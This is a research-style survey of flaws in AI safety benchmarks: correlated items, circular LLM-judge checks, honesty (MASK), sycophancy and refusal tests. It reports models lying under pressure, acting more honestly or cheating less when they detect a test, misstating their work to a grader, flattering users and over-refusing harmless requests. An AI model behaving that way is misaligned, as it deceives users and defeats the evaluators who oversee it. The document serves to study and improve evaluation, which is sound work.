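For example, if 1,000 items are written from 100 templates, ten per template, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.5, the set carries as much information as about 182 independent items (1,000 / 5.5). If a model refuses 70% of the items, treating all 1,000 as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 73%. The correct interval is more than twice as wide, from about 63% to 77%. A second model that refuses 75% would seem clearly better under the narrower intervals, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

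Related questions make scores less precise in honestly made benchmarks too. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analyzed results from Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 3.05 times as large after Miller accounted for questions that shared a passage, so the score was about as precise as one from 1,030 independent questions. For MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between translations of the same problem. For RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10, so grouped items don't always matter much.

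Items by the same writer can form a group even without a template, and when one person writes hundreds of items, even a weak resemblance among them can greatly reduce the information they provide. In Anthropic's early red-teaming project, about 50 people wrote some 31,000 of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each. If the results of two attacks by the same person had a correlation of just 0.02, an invented figure, those 31,000 attacks would carry only about as much information as 2,300 independent ones.

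Miller's correction requires the analyst to know which items belong together. For DROP the groups are obvious because the passages are in the file. When annotators secretly share templates or one person works from several accounts, the file has no column that identifies the groups, and the buyer will probably publish the narrow interval. The correction also needs enough groups to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), which introduces a test of language models' cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups.

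Widening the uncertainty interval doesn't fix poor coverage. If all 100 templates involve strangers, the score won't measure performance on stalking by former partners.

### Circular checks of LLM judges

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement with human labels supports an LLM judge only if those labels are valid. If annotators got the labels from a model similar to the judge, agreement partly measures how similar the two models are.

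Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time. A third of the "human" labels used to check it come from a chatbot related to the judge, which agrees with it on 95% of items, and the rest are correct. The judge's measured accuracy is (2/3 × 80%) + (1/3 × 95%) = 85%. A second judge, unrelated to the chatbot, is right 83% of the time but agrees with the chatbot on only 75% of items, so its measured accuracy is about 80%. Going by these scores, a benchmark maker would choose the worse judge. A third is about the rate of LLM use researchers found for medical summaries, but the rate for labeling is unknown.

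The effect can be much larger on subjective tasks. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's score for one theme, trust and relationships in community organizations, was 0.28 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.82 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found that even expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. Annotators in both experiments may have adopted some suggestions because they were good, so not all of the increase is necessarily error.

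Circular labels also prevent the Rogan–Gladen correction from working. Suppose 4% of a model's responses are unsafe, and the judge misses half of them because they are politely worded, so the measured rate is 2%. If the annotators' chatbot misses the same responses, the calibration set will show no false negatives, and the corrected rate will still be 2%. It is plausible that the two models share such a weakness, since research reviewed by Chehbouni and colleagues found that adding an apology to an unsafe text can lead a safety judge to call it harmless.

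### Wrong conclusions from LLM labels

Researchers also use labels to test hypotheses, such as whether a chatbot refuses more often when users mention their religion. A few labeling errors can change the answer if they are more common in one group than the other. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens when a language model replaces human annotators. The paper uses "hacking" to mean that the choice of model or prompt leads to a false conclusion, intentionally or not.

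One study took 37 labeling tasks from published social science, including hate speech and misinformation, and had 18 large language models (LLMs) produce 13 million labels. It then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with the human labels and once with the LLM labels. A typical hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The LLM labels led to a different conclusion about 31% of the time for the best models and about half the time for the smallest. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. GPT-4o found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, missed 32% of the real differences, and reversed the direction of another 4%.

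Accurate labels reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but didn't remove it. On one task, a model scored 0.96 out of 1 against the human labels and still produced wrong conclusions 16% of the time. The risk was highest when the result was close to the threshold for statistical significance. It did not correlate with how well the human annotators agreed with each other, so a high kappa on the human labels did not mean the risk was low.

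In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one, so deliberate manipulation was easy. An annotator who secretly uses a chatbot also chooses a model and a prompt, but without knowing what hypothesis the buyer will test.

The models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer errors. The comparison also treats the conclusion from the human labels as correct, although a borderline result could change with a different sample of texts. Baumann and colleagues reduced doubt about the human labels by removing items on which the annotators disagreed, but this probably also made the tasks easier for the models.

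Researchers tested 21 ways to reduce the risk of drawing false conclusions from LLM labels. Using 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they combined human and LLM labels without a statistical correction. Corrections also reduced false positives, but increased the share of real differences the researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points. The human labels protect against false positives only if the people who produced them didn't use a chatbot.

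## Honesty benchmarks

A model is honest when it says what it believes, and accurate when what it believes is true. A chatbot that names Sydney as the capital of Australia is honest but inaccurate if it believes that answer. If it believes the capital is Canberra but says "Sydney" to please a customer, it is dishonest, even though its belief is accurate.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI developers for presenting tests of factual knowledge as tests of honesty. A model can look more honest on such a test just because it knows more.

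Accuracy and honesty benchmarks also require different work from annotators. For an accuracy benchmark, annotators write questions with a single right answer and look that answer up, so anyone with the same sources can check the answers later. For an honesty benchmark, they write situations designed to elicit lies from a model. Those situations must be believable to the model, which reviewers can't check against a reference source.

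### How MASK measures lying

MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) comes from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. It has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a proposition, a simple statement with a value to fill in, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was ___". The ground truth is the correct value, here 11.4%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state something else. For this proposition, the prompt might be a request for a press release on behalf of an official who has promised that poverty is below 5%. Belief questions then cover the same fact in neutral wording.

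The model under test receives the pressure prompt once and the direct belief question three times. For yes-or-no propositions, it also answers two related questions. If its answers are inconsistent, it counts as having no belief. An LLM judge extracts the value that each response asserts, and a program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief. A response counts as a lie if the two differ and as an evasion if the model avoids committing to an answer. In about a quarter of the examples, the prompt supplies the facts, so there are no belief questions.

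For most examples, a wrong reference answer would distort a model's accuracy score but not its honesty score, which depends mainly on the pressure prompts and the judge.

The headline score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so it also counts examples where the model evaded the question or had no stable belief. In 2025, Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, gave explicitly honest answers on 13.9% of the examples and lied on 13.1%, for a score of 86.9%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was explicitly honest on 47.6% but scored 73.4%. The small model probably scored higher because it often had no stable belief to contradict.

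Some researchers instead report the share of answers that are explicitly honest, which gives the same model a much lower score. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) give Llama 3.1 8B an honesty score of 20.8% in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*. Under the headline formula, Ren and colleagues' figures would give it 76.5%. Góral and colleagues raised the model's score to 38.0% by adjusting its internal activity while it answered, without retraining it.

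Neither measure detects when a model misleads by leaving something out. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement of *The MASK Benchmark* acknowledges that lies of omission count as evasions.

To check the judge, Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand at every step that relied on it. The final results from these labels matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterward, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statements had been true. Excluding evasions, its admissions matched the automated verdicts in 83.6% of cases.

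### Who wrote the pressure prompts

Ren and colleagues first tried to generate pressure prompts automatically, but the prompts were low quality and lacked variety. They then turned to human contributors trained by full-time employees. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could submit only three tasks at first. Employees reviewed this early work and returned anything unsatisfactory with feedback. Some contributors later became reviewers, and employees audited samples of their reviews. Independent auditors also checked 10% of the completed tasks, aiming to keep the error rate below 5%.

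The language model o3-mini then screened the prompts for problems such as fictional settings or explicit instructions to lie. About 65% of the prompts remained after the filtering, according to Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's leaderboard page. Finally, the lead authors read nearly every example and removed or improved the weak ones.

Language models did much of the remaining work, and this was disclosed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the propositions and belief questions. Claude and GPT-4o together supplied the ground truth, and a person searched for the answer only if the two models disagreed. People therefore spent most of their effort on the pressure prompts, which the models had written badly.

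One of the paper's design rules is to avoid LLM-generated prompts, which the researchers associate with placeholder names like "ABC Company" and "John Doe". These and other unrealistic details can make a prompt look like a test whose output will never deceive anyone.

These are more checks than most benchmark makers describe, but they mainly catch prompts that look artificial or break the rules. A contributor could have a chatbot write a prompt, replace "ABC Company" with a plausible name, and pass. Ren and colleagues describe no specific check for chatbot-written prompts, such as keystroke records, and don't report how much contributors earned.

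The acceptance rule may also have encouraged shortcuts. Scale Labs says contributors wrote their prompts against seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, and the o3-mini filter accepted only prompts that produced a deceptive response. Contributors therefore had to make a model fail, as they did for Humanity's Last Exam. It is unknown whether their pay depended on this.

### Scores in 2026

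In the original 2025 results, ten prominent models lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest.

Many newer models do much better. By October 2026, the top two scores on Scale's leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, were about 96%. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card from April, gives 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was less honest on the public examples than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview.

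Other models still lie often. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives normalized scores of around 45% for its own model and most of those it was compared with, and 88.3% for the open model gpt-oss-120b. The normalization adjusts for questions on which a model has no belief, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

The highest-scoring models lie so rarely that grading errors can outnumber their lies. A model that scores 95.4% lies on 4.6% of the examples, about a third of the 13.6% on which the judge and the human labelers disagreed in 2025. The disagreement rate may well be lower now, because plainly honest answers are easy to grade, but the 2025 check used older models' responses and can't establish that.

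The definition of a lie can matter even more than the judge. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a dishonesty rate of 27% on a modified version of MASK, down from 43% for Grok 4. xAI then introduced "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. On this version, the rate was 0.67% in the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and 1.90% in the *Grok 4.6 Model Card*. Without scores for one model under both rules, readers can't tell how much of the drop from 27% came from better behavior.

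Developers can use honesty benchmark scores when they decide whether to release a model. According to the LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI's framework limited the dishonesty rate on MASK to 50%, but a week after publishing it the company announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. For Grok 4.5, xAI treated the score as an indicator to track instead of a pass-or-fail test.

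### What an LLM-written prompt could do to the score

Suppose a contributor asks a chatbot for a pressure prompt about the poverty rate, and the chatbot invents a spokesman named John Doe who works for ABC Company. A model taking the test may detect that the situation is artificial. It might then write the false press release because nobody will be deceived. MASK would record a lie, even though the paper defines lying as an attempt to make someone believe a falsehood. The pipeline doesn't check for this intent separately, because the prompts are supposed to create that intent.

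The model might also answer more honestly than usual because it detects signs that it is being graded. MASK would then record an honest answer from a model that might lie to a real customer.

Suppose a model lies on 30% of realistic prompts, and a chatbot secretly wrote one-fifth of the benchmark. If the model plays along with the artificial prompts and lies on 60% of them, its measured rate rises to 36%. If it becomes cautious and lies on only 10% of them, the rate falls to 26%. Its honesty in realistic situations is the same in both cases. A second model that lies equally often on realistic prompts but never notices anything artificial would still score 30%, so the two models would appear to differ in honesty when they differ in how well they recognize a test.

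MASK required prompts to draw a deceptive response from older models, which probably favored prompts that models play along with. A prompt that made the older models suspicious and honest would have failed this requirement, while one that they treated as a game could have passed. Newer models might react to the same prompt differently.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than its predecessors to play along with system prompts that steered it toward claims it didn't believe, such as that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model described the claims as false but "low-harm". Anthropic counts this as a decline in honesty, but under xAI's rule some of these responses might not count as lies. These results don't indicate that a chatbot wrote the prompts, since people can also write prompts that a model doesn't take seriously.

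### Whether models notice tests and change their behavior

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Ren and colleagues present their rule about placeholder names as a lesson from building the benchmark, and they report no experiment comparing human-written and LLM-written versions of the same prompt. The evidence from 2026 concerns evaluation awareness more generally.

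In automated safety audits, Grok 4.20 mentioned about 9% of the time that it might be in a test. xAI notes that the model could also have been aware of a test without mentioning it, and says it has worked to make the scenarios more realistic.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to look for unspoken awareness of being evaluated. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post (cheema, 2026), gives the rate as 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A transcript counts only if a judge model connects the awareness to a concrete choice the evaluated model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. The direction determines whether a published honesty score is too high or too low.

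In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting way to cheat, sometimes adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With the line, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This suggests that a clue about testing can affect one model far more than its immediate predecessor. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The experiment also measured cheating on one task instead of lying, and an explicit announcement is a much stronger hint than a spokesman named John Doe.

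The same post shows that people who label honesty by hand can miss false statements when they skim. When an automated grader flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating on other tasks, peralice skimmed the transcripts and at first believed the model's explanations over the grader's verdict. A closer look showed that the model had misstated the numbers its code used.

### SimpleQA and its cleaned version

OpenAI's SimpleQA is an accuracy benchmark with 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. It overlaps with honesty in one respect, because a model can admit it doesn't know. The score combines the share of all questions a model answers correctly with the share it gets right among those it attempts. But a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model believed it or was knowingly guessing.

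Human annotators, whom the paper calls AI trainers, wrote the questions for the benchmark in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Each trainer supplied an answer and a supporting link, and at least one of four responses from OpenAI models had to be wrong. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers kept the question only if the two answers matched. They also required sources from at least two different websites.

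As a final check, a third trainer answered 1,000 of the questions, and ChatGPT graded 56 of those answers as wrong. The researchers read all 56 and found that ChatGPT had misgraded 15 and the trainer had made mistakes on 13, such as misreading a source. The other 28 were due to problems with the questions or reference answers, so the researchers estimated an error rate of about 3%. One question had two right answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

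A team at Google later found repetition that these checks weren't designed to catch. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) counted 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, eight about the codes of regional transport offices in India, and seven about episodes of *South Park*. The researchers suspect that individual trainers wrote many of these sets because of "misaligned incentives", though OpenAI's release contained no trainer IDs to confirm this. A second trainer who checks one municipality's founding date has no reason to object, because the repetition is visible only across the whole dataset.

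Haas and colleagues cut the benchmark to 1,000 questions. They removed those that shared a source or closely resembled one another, balanced the topics and answer types, and checked the answers against search results and the original links. They also removed some questions for reasons other than faults, dropping 809, for example, because the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI companies could use their sites.

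When the researchers checked for conflicting sources, they removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or 12%. By then they had favored questions that three leading models all got wrong, which concentrates errors, as it did in Humanity's Last Exam. The 12% rate therefore doesn't show that the original 3% estimate was four times too low.

The change in Gemini 2.5 Pro's score at each step helps show how much each fault mattered. Removing repetitive questions lowered the score only slightly, from 55.1% to 54.4%, though repetition mainly affects a score's precision. Resolving the conflicts and allowing a reasonable margin on numerical answers raised it from 54.0% to 58.4%. The researchers then kept only the hardest 1,000 questions, which lowered it to 55.6%.

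The top five of the 13 models kept their order. Lower down, DeepSeek R1 moved ahead of Claude Opus 4, and o4-mini overtook Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4o and the two Claude models lost 3.5 to 4.4 points, but the selection of hard questions may explain much of this. Those questions were chosen using GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o was therefore partly graded on questions picked because it had failed them, and the newer Claude models may share weaknesses with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Google's own model led on both versions, but its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3, so the cleaning didn't obviously favor it.

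### Undisclosed LLM use in these benchmarks

Haas and colleagues measured repetition and faulty answers in SimpleQA, but they did not test whether the trainers had used chatbots. Writing style would be a poor guide, because OpenAI had ChatGPT lightly rewrite the questions for grammar and punctuation, including any that trainers wrote themselves. Undetected chatbot use matters less for SimpleQA than it might, since anyone can check the answers.

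MASK's pressure prompts have no such outside check. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Scale Labs reports an audit for undisclosed LLM use. The 500 private examples can reveal whether a model has memorized public prompts, but they came from the same pool of annotators and the same process as the public ones, so any habit the writers shared, including reliance on a chatbot, would affect both sets. The claim that secretly LLM-written prompts would distort an honesty score is therefore an inference from how models react to signs that they are being tested, and nobody has measured this effect in MASK's published scores.

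## Sycophancy benchmarks

A model is sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgment. It might drop a correct answer because the user objects, or assure someone who behaved badly that they did nothing wrong. Users are often right, so a benchmark needs a standard for what the model should have said to distinguish sycophancy from justified agreement. Some tests use a checkable answer, while others use what people would say, and contractors can do far more damage to the second kind.

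### Tests with a checkable answer

SycEval asks a model a question about math or medicine and then disputes the answer. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran it on three small open models in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. The objections came in four strengths, from simple disagreement to a citation. The score is the rate at which a model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one, so switching from a wrong answer to a right one doesn't count against it. The finished models scored 43%, 46% and 68%.

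As with SimpleQA, anyone can check the reference answers, so contractors' mistakes and undisclosed chatbot use are a smaller threat to this kind of test.

An older test by Perez and colleagues measures how often a model sides with a user's opinions. A fictional user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. Neither position has to be correct. If the users are evenly split between the positions, a model that ignores their beliefs will agree with them half the time. The three models that Yang and colleagues tested agreed 92% to 94% of the time.

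Sycophancy benchmarks need to include questions without checkable answers, because models flatter people most on those. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses on moral reasoning, compared with 1.3% on economics questions and 0.3% on chemistry.

### ELEPHANT's human baseline

The benchmark ELEPHANT compares models with people on requests for personal advice. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 3,027 of these requests, each with a human reply. Of these, 39 came from advice columns and the rest from three Reddit forums, so columnists and forum users wrote the replies rather than a vendor's annotators.

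GPT-4o labeled the human replies and those of eight models for four behaviors that protect a user's self-image:

| Behavior | Models (average) | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user or expresses empathy | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges instead of giving direct advice | 87% | 20% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, such as journaling | 53% | 17% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 90% | 60% |

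To check GPT-4o's labels, three students and researchers familiar with the project labeled 150 examples of each behavior. Their majority label matched GPT-4o's more than 83% of the time.

A separate test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The top comment on each post blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 42% of cases on average.

Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in the original SycEval study, so one kind of test can't replace the other.

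Sycophancy may not account for the whole gap between models and Reddit users. Cheng and colleagues don't treat the human replies as correct answers, and they note that strangers on a forum may give different advice from close friends. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) adds that models and people often differ in their moral judgments anyway, which may explain part of the gap.

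Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, object that ELEPHANT can count ordinary kindness as a failure. They imagine a user whose friends have just humiliated them for believing the earth is flat. A good reply would sympathize about the humiliation and say that the earth is round, but ELEPHANT would count the sympathy as validation.

A later version of ELEPHANT includes a test that depends less on how warm or blunt people's replies usually are. To catch models that side with whoever is asking, the test uses 1,591 pairs of posts that tell the same story from opposite sides. A model fails if it tells both parties that they did nothing wrong.

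### A baseline with chatbot replies in it

A company that wanted a human baseline for new questions or another language might buy the replies from a vendor. Suppose that, as in ELEPHANT, the model under test reassures the user in 76% of its replies and unaided people do so in 22%, a true gap of 54 percentage points.

Now suppose a chatbot secretly wrote a third of the "human" replies, about the rate researchers estimated for medical summaries. If that chatbot reassures users as often as the model under test, the baseline becomes:

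(2/3 × 22%) + (1/3 × 76%) = 40%

The measured gap is 36 points, a third smaller than the true one. In general, if a share *c* of the replies comes from such a chatbot, the measured gap is (1 − *c*) times the true gap.

The contamination wouldn't change the order of the models, because each one's score is compared with the same baseline. But it could reverse the comparison with people. A model that reassures users 35% of the time is 13 points above the true baseline but 5 points below the contaminated one, so its developer might wrongly report that it flatters users less than a person would.

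The buyer would have trouble noticing that a chatbot wrote a reply. A chatbot's sympathetic reply to someone going through a breakup contains no factual error, and many people write sympathetic replies too. Labels carry a similar risk when annotators adopt a model's suggestions.

### Honest raters who reward agreement

Even annotators who work carefully and alone may prefer a response that agrees with the user. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that sycophancy was common in five AI assistants. They also found that people often preferred well-written sycophantic responses, and that models trained to predict people's preferences often scored these responses higher.

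Later studies have found a weaker and less consistent preference for sycophantic responses. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three datasets that record which of two responses a rater preferred. The preferred responses were more reassuring and less direct, but no more likely to accept the user's assumptions or to suggest only ways of coping.

*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta paper by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, used an LLM judge to grade how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful response, the preferred response was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on responses, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators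 in five countries to study differences in values. Ties in agreeableness were the most common result in all three datasets.

Some of this preference was reasonable because the user was right. But when the user made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the gap was still 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable response. The bias apparently depends a lot on who the raters are and what the project asks them to do.

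Chatbot Arena's voters don't work for a vendor under a pay rule, so the shortcuts contractors take are unlikely to explain their preference for agreement. Removing cheaters wouldn't remove a bias like this and could make it more visible. Suppose honest raters choose the flattering response 60% of the time, and one rater in five clicks at random. The flattering response then wins 58% of the time overall, and removing the random clickers raises that to 60%.

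Rater bias may explain less of models' sycophancy than researchers once assumed. Yang and colleagues tested their three models after each stage of training, using SycEval, the opinion test and ELEPHANT. Before training on preference data, the models already scored at least 92% as high as they did afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Larger commercial models might behave differently. The finding concerns what causes sycophancy in models, so it doesn't make biased labels any safer to use in a benchmark.

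### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some annotators have no preference to report, not even a biased one. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on raters' judgments.) They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that many people gave nearly random answers when researchers repeated a political question months later. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

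Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets with 100-point ratings. PRISM contains ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. When the same annotator rated two similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the PRISM pairs and 36% of the PluriHarms pairs.

The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator gave clearly different scores to the same exchange. They classified 25 as non-attitudes. In one, a user wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the same annotator rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classified another 14 as "constructed preferences", which people form on the spot from whatever stands out. One annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time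 and evasive the second.

The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. Some of the annotators may also have been bored or careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, but someone can pass a check and still rush through the next item.

Inconsistent ratings can affect a dataset's conclusions whatever their cause. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better models.

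Labeling sycophancy seems likely to produce the same problem, though neither dataset asked annotators to do it. An annotator might have to decide whether a chatbot was too supportive of someone who skipped a sister's wedding. Many people have never considered how supportive a chatbot should be, so their answer could depend on whose distress they noticed first, the user's or the sister's.

A made-up answer looks the same as a careless click in the delivered file, so a vendor that dismissed everyone with inconsistent ratings would lose some honest annotators along with the cheaters. Unstable human labels also make an LLM judge harder to validate. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that a judge's correlation with human labels can look artificially high when people are very uncertain about those labels.

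### Project Lily

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media in September 2026, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' prompts, and sometimes whole conversations, and to rate and critique the chatbot's replies. Internal documents showed that the contractors were training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself as if it were human.

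The contractors don't see usernames. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes reveals past uses of the chatbot and where the user may live. OpenAI says software removes personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

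The summary is a privacy risk, but it could help a rater recognize sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A rater who can't see the profile may not realize that the model adjusted its answer to suit the user.

Real conversations also avoid the artificial details that can help a model recognize a test. But they have no reference answers, so the ratings depend on how much flattery each contractor considers excessive. If some contractors asked a chatbot to make that judgment, as others did before companies supplying OpenAI dismissed them, they might train ChatGPT on another model's standard for acceptable flattery. Project Lily produces data for improving a model, and Cox's report isn't evidence that any published benchmark score is wrong.

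### Tests that models write and grade

Many sycophancy tests now use no contractors, which can prevent most contractor misconduct. In FIGS, one language model drafts a scenario, a second plays the user for five messages, and a third grades the conversation. The 500 scenarios are only loosely based on real forum questions. Even the older opinion test used biographies written by a model.

Automation also makes much larger tests affordable. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave each of 13 models 4,950 prompts across 275 roles, which would have been too expensive to have people grade. With no annotators involved, nobody can paste the prompts into a chatbot or rush through the ratings to earn more per hour.

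Building a test without contractors is a good way to avoid misconduct, but the test can still measure the wrong thing. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* uses keywords and patterns to detect whether a model agrees with the user's opinion, and it counts agreement as sycophancy even when the opinion is sensible.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid that mistake in their own test, SycoDrift, by recording whether each claim deserves agreement. Each of its 3,298 messages from fictional users is meant to apply a particular pressure tactic, such as flattery or hostility. When the researchers had two other models check 210 messages, both found the intended tactic in 75.7%, but they agreed that it was the main tactic in only 23.3%. A score for "flattery" would therefore often measure something else as well. The researchers say their main comparisons don't depend on separating the tactics.

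Selection can also distort a test written by a model. For each slot in FIGS, Pulipaka and colleagues created two scenarios and tried both on a DeepSeek model. If the model failed only one, they kept that one. This makes the test harder, but it also favors situations that exploit the DeepSeek model's weaknesses. A model's failure rate on FIGS therefore isn't an estimate of how often it flatters users in ordinary conversations.

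Grading instructions can also affect sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used LLM judges to train a small model, with instructions that either emphasized or played down values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the instructions emphasized these values. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. A benchmark's judge could be similarly lenient toward inappropriate agreement.

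People still have to decide whether a judge's standard is reasonable. For SycoDrift, the researchers and other experts labeled 398 examples, and the judge agreed with them about 92% of the time. Using experts avoids the pay rules and anonymity of contract work, but it lets a few specialists decide how much agreement with a user is too much. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed an eight-item questionnaire for human raters, then had three language models apply it to 838 conversations because human rating is expensive. If a benchmark maker bought the initial human ratings from a vendor, contractor misconduct could still affect which questions the models later apply.

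## Refusal benchmarks

A chatbot can mishandle a sensitive request by helping someone who wants to do harm, or by refusing to answer an innocent question, which researchers call over-refusal. A developer can easily eliminate one mistake by accepting the other, since a model that refuses everything never helps anyone do harm. A benchmark therefore has to test for both to show whether a model can tell harmful requests from innocent ones.

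Writers have to write requests that a malicious person might really send to test for harmful answers, and harmless requests that look harmful, such as "How do I kill a frozen program?", to test for over-refusal. XSTest and OR-Bench are benchmarks for over-refusal. ChiSafe-PAS, the Chinese benchmark introduced in *Beyond English and Evasion*, also includes some harmless requests of this kind. In one, a user relieves stress by punching a pillow and spells part of the word "pillow" in Latin letters. People also use that kind of spelling to evade filters, but a friendly response is right here.

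Both tests also need people to label the model's responses, or to check an LLM judge that does.

### How MLCommons bought its prompts

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes in unusual detail how the consortium MLCommons bought the prompts for its AILuminate benchmark. Version 1.0 covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, hate and financial advice without a disclaimer. A model's score is the percentage of its responses that violate a written standard. The score doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that refused every request would qualify for the top grade on its score alone. MLCommons discourages developers from training models to refuse whole topics in the test and can exclude those who do.

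MLCommons considered more than 25 potential suppliers and invited six to submit full proposals and attend interviews. Six of its members scored the proposals on five criteria, including previous work, method and cost. After a second interview, MLCommons chose three suppliers, which delivered roughly equal numbers of prompts.

The English version has 24,000 prompts, split evenly between a practice set and an official set. Each set has 1,000 prompts per hazard. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks directly, and others imitate a user who knows a few tricks, such as claiming to be an AI safety researcher. MLCommons publishes a tenth of the practice set and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set secret and has reserve prompts that it can swap in. If a model does worse on the new prompts, its developer might have tuned it to the old ones.

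MLCommons required suppliers to state whether an LLM had generated or translated any part of each prompt. Suppliers could write variants of an original "seed" prompt if the variants weren't essentially the same, but they had to hand over the template and explain it. These disclosures let a buyer analyze LLM-written prompts separately and work out the effective sample size. MLCommons also prohibited suppliers by contract from licensing the prompts to multiple parties.

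The declarations of LLM use are reliable only if suppliers know how their writers work. If a writer hides chatbot use from the supplier, the metadata will describe the prompt as human-written. The paper's appendix lists LLM-written prompts as a possible failure of the benchmark. One remedy it lists is to check whether a model that helped write the prompts has an advantage on the test, but this is impossible if nobody knows that the model helped.

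### What 15 volunteers could notice

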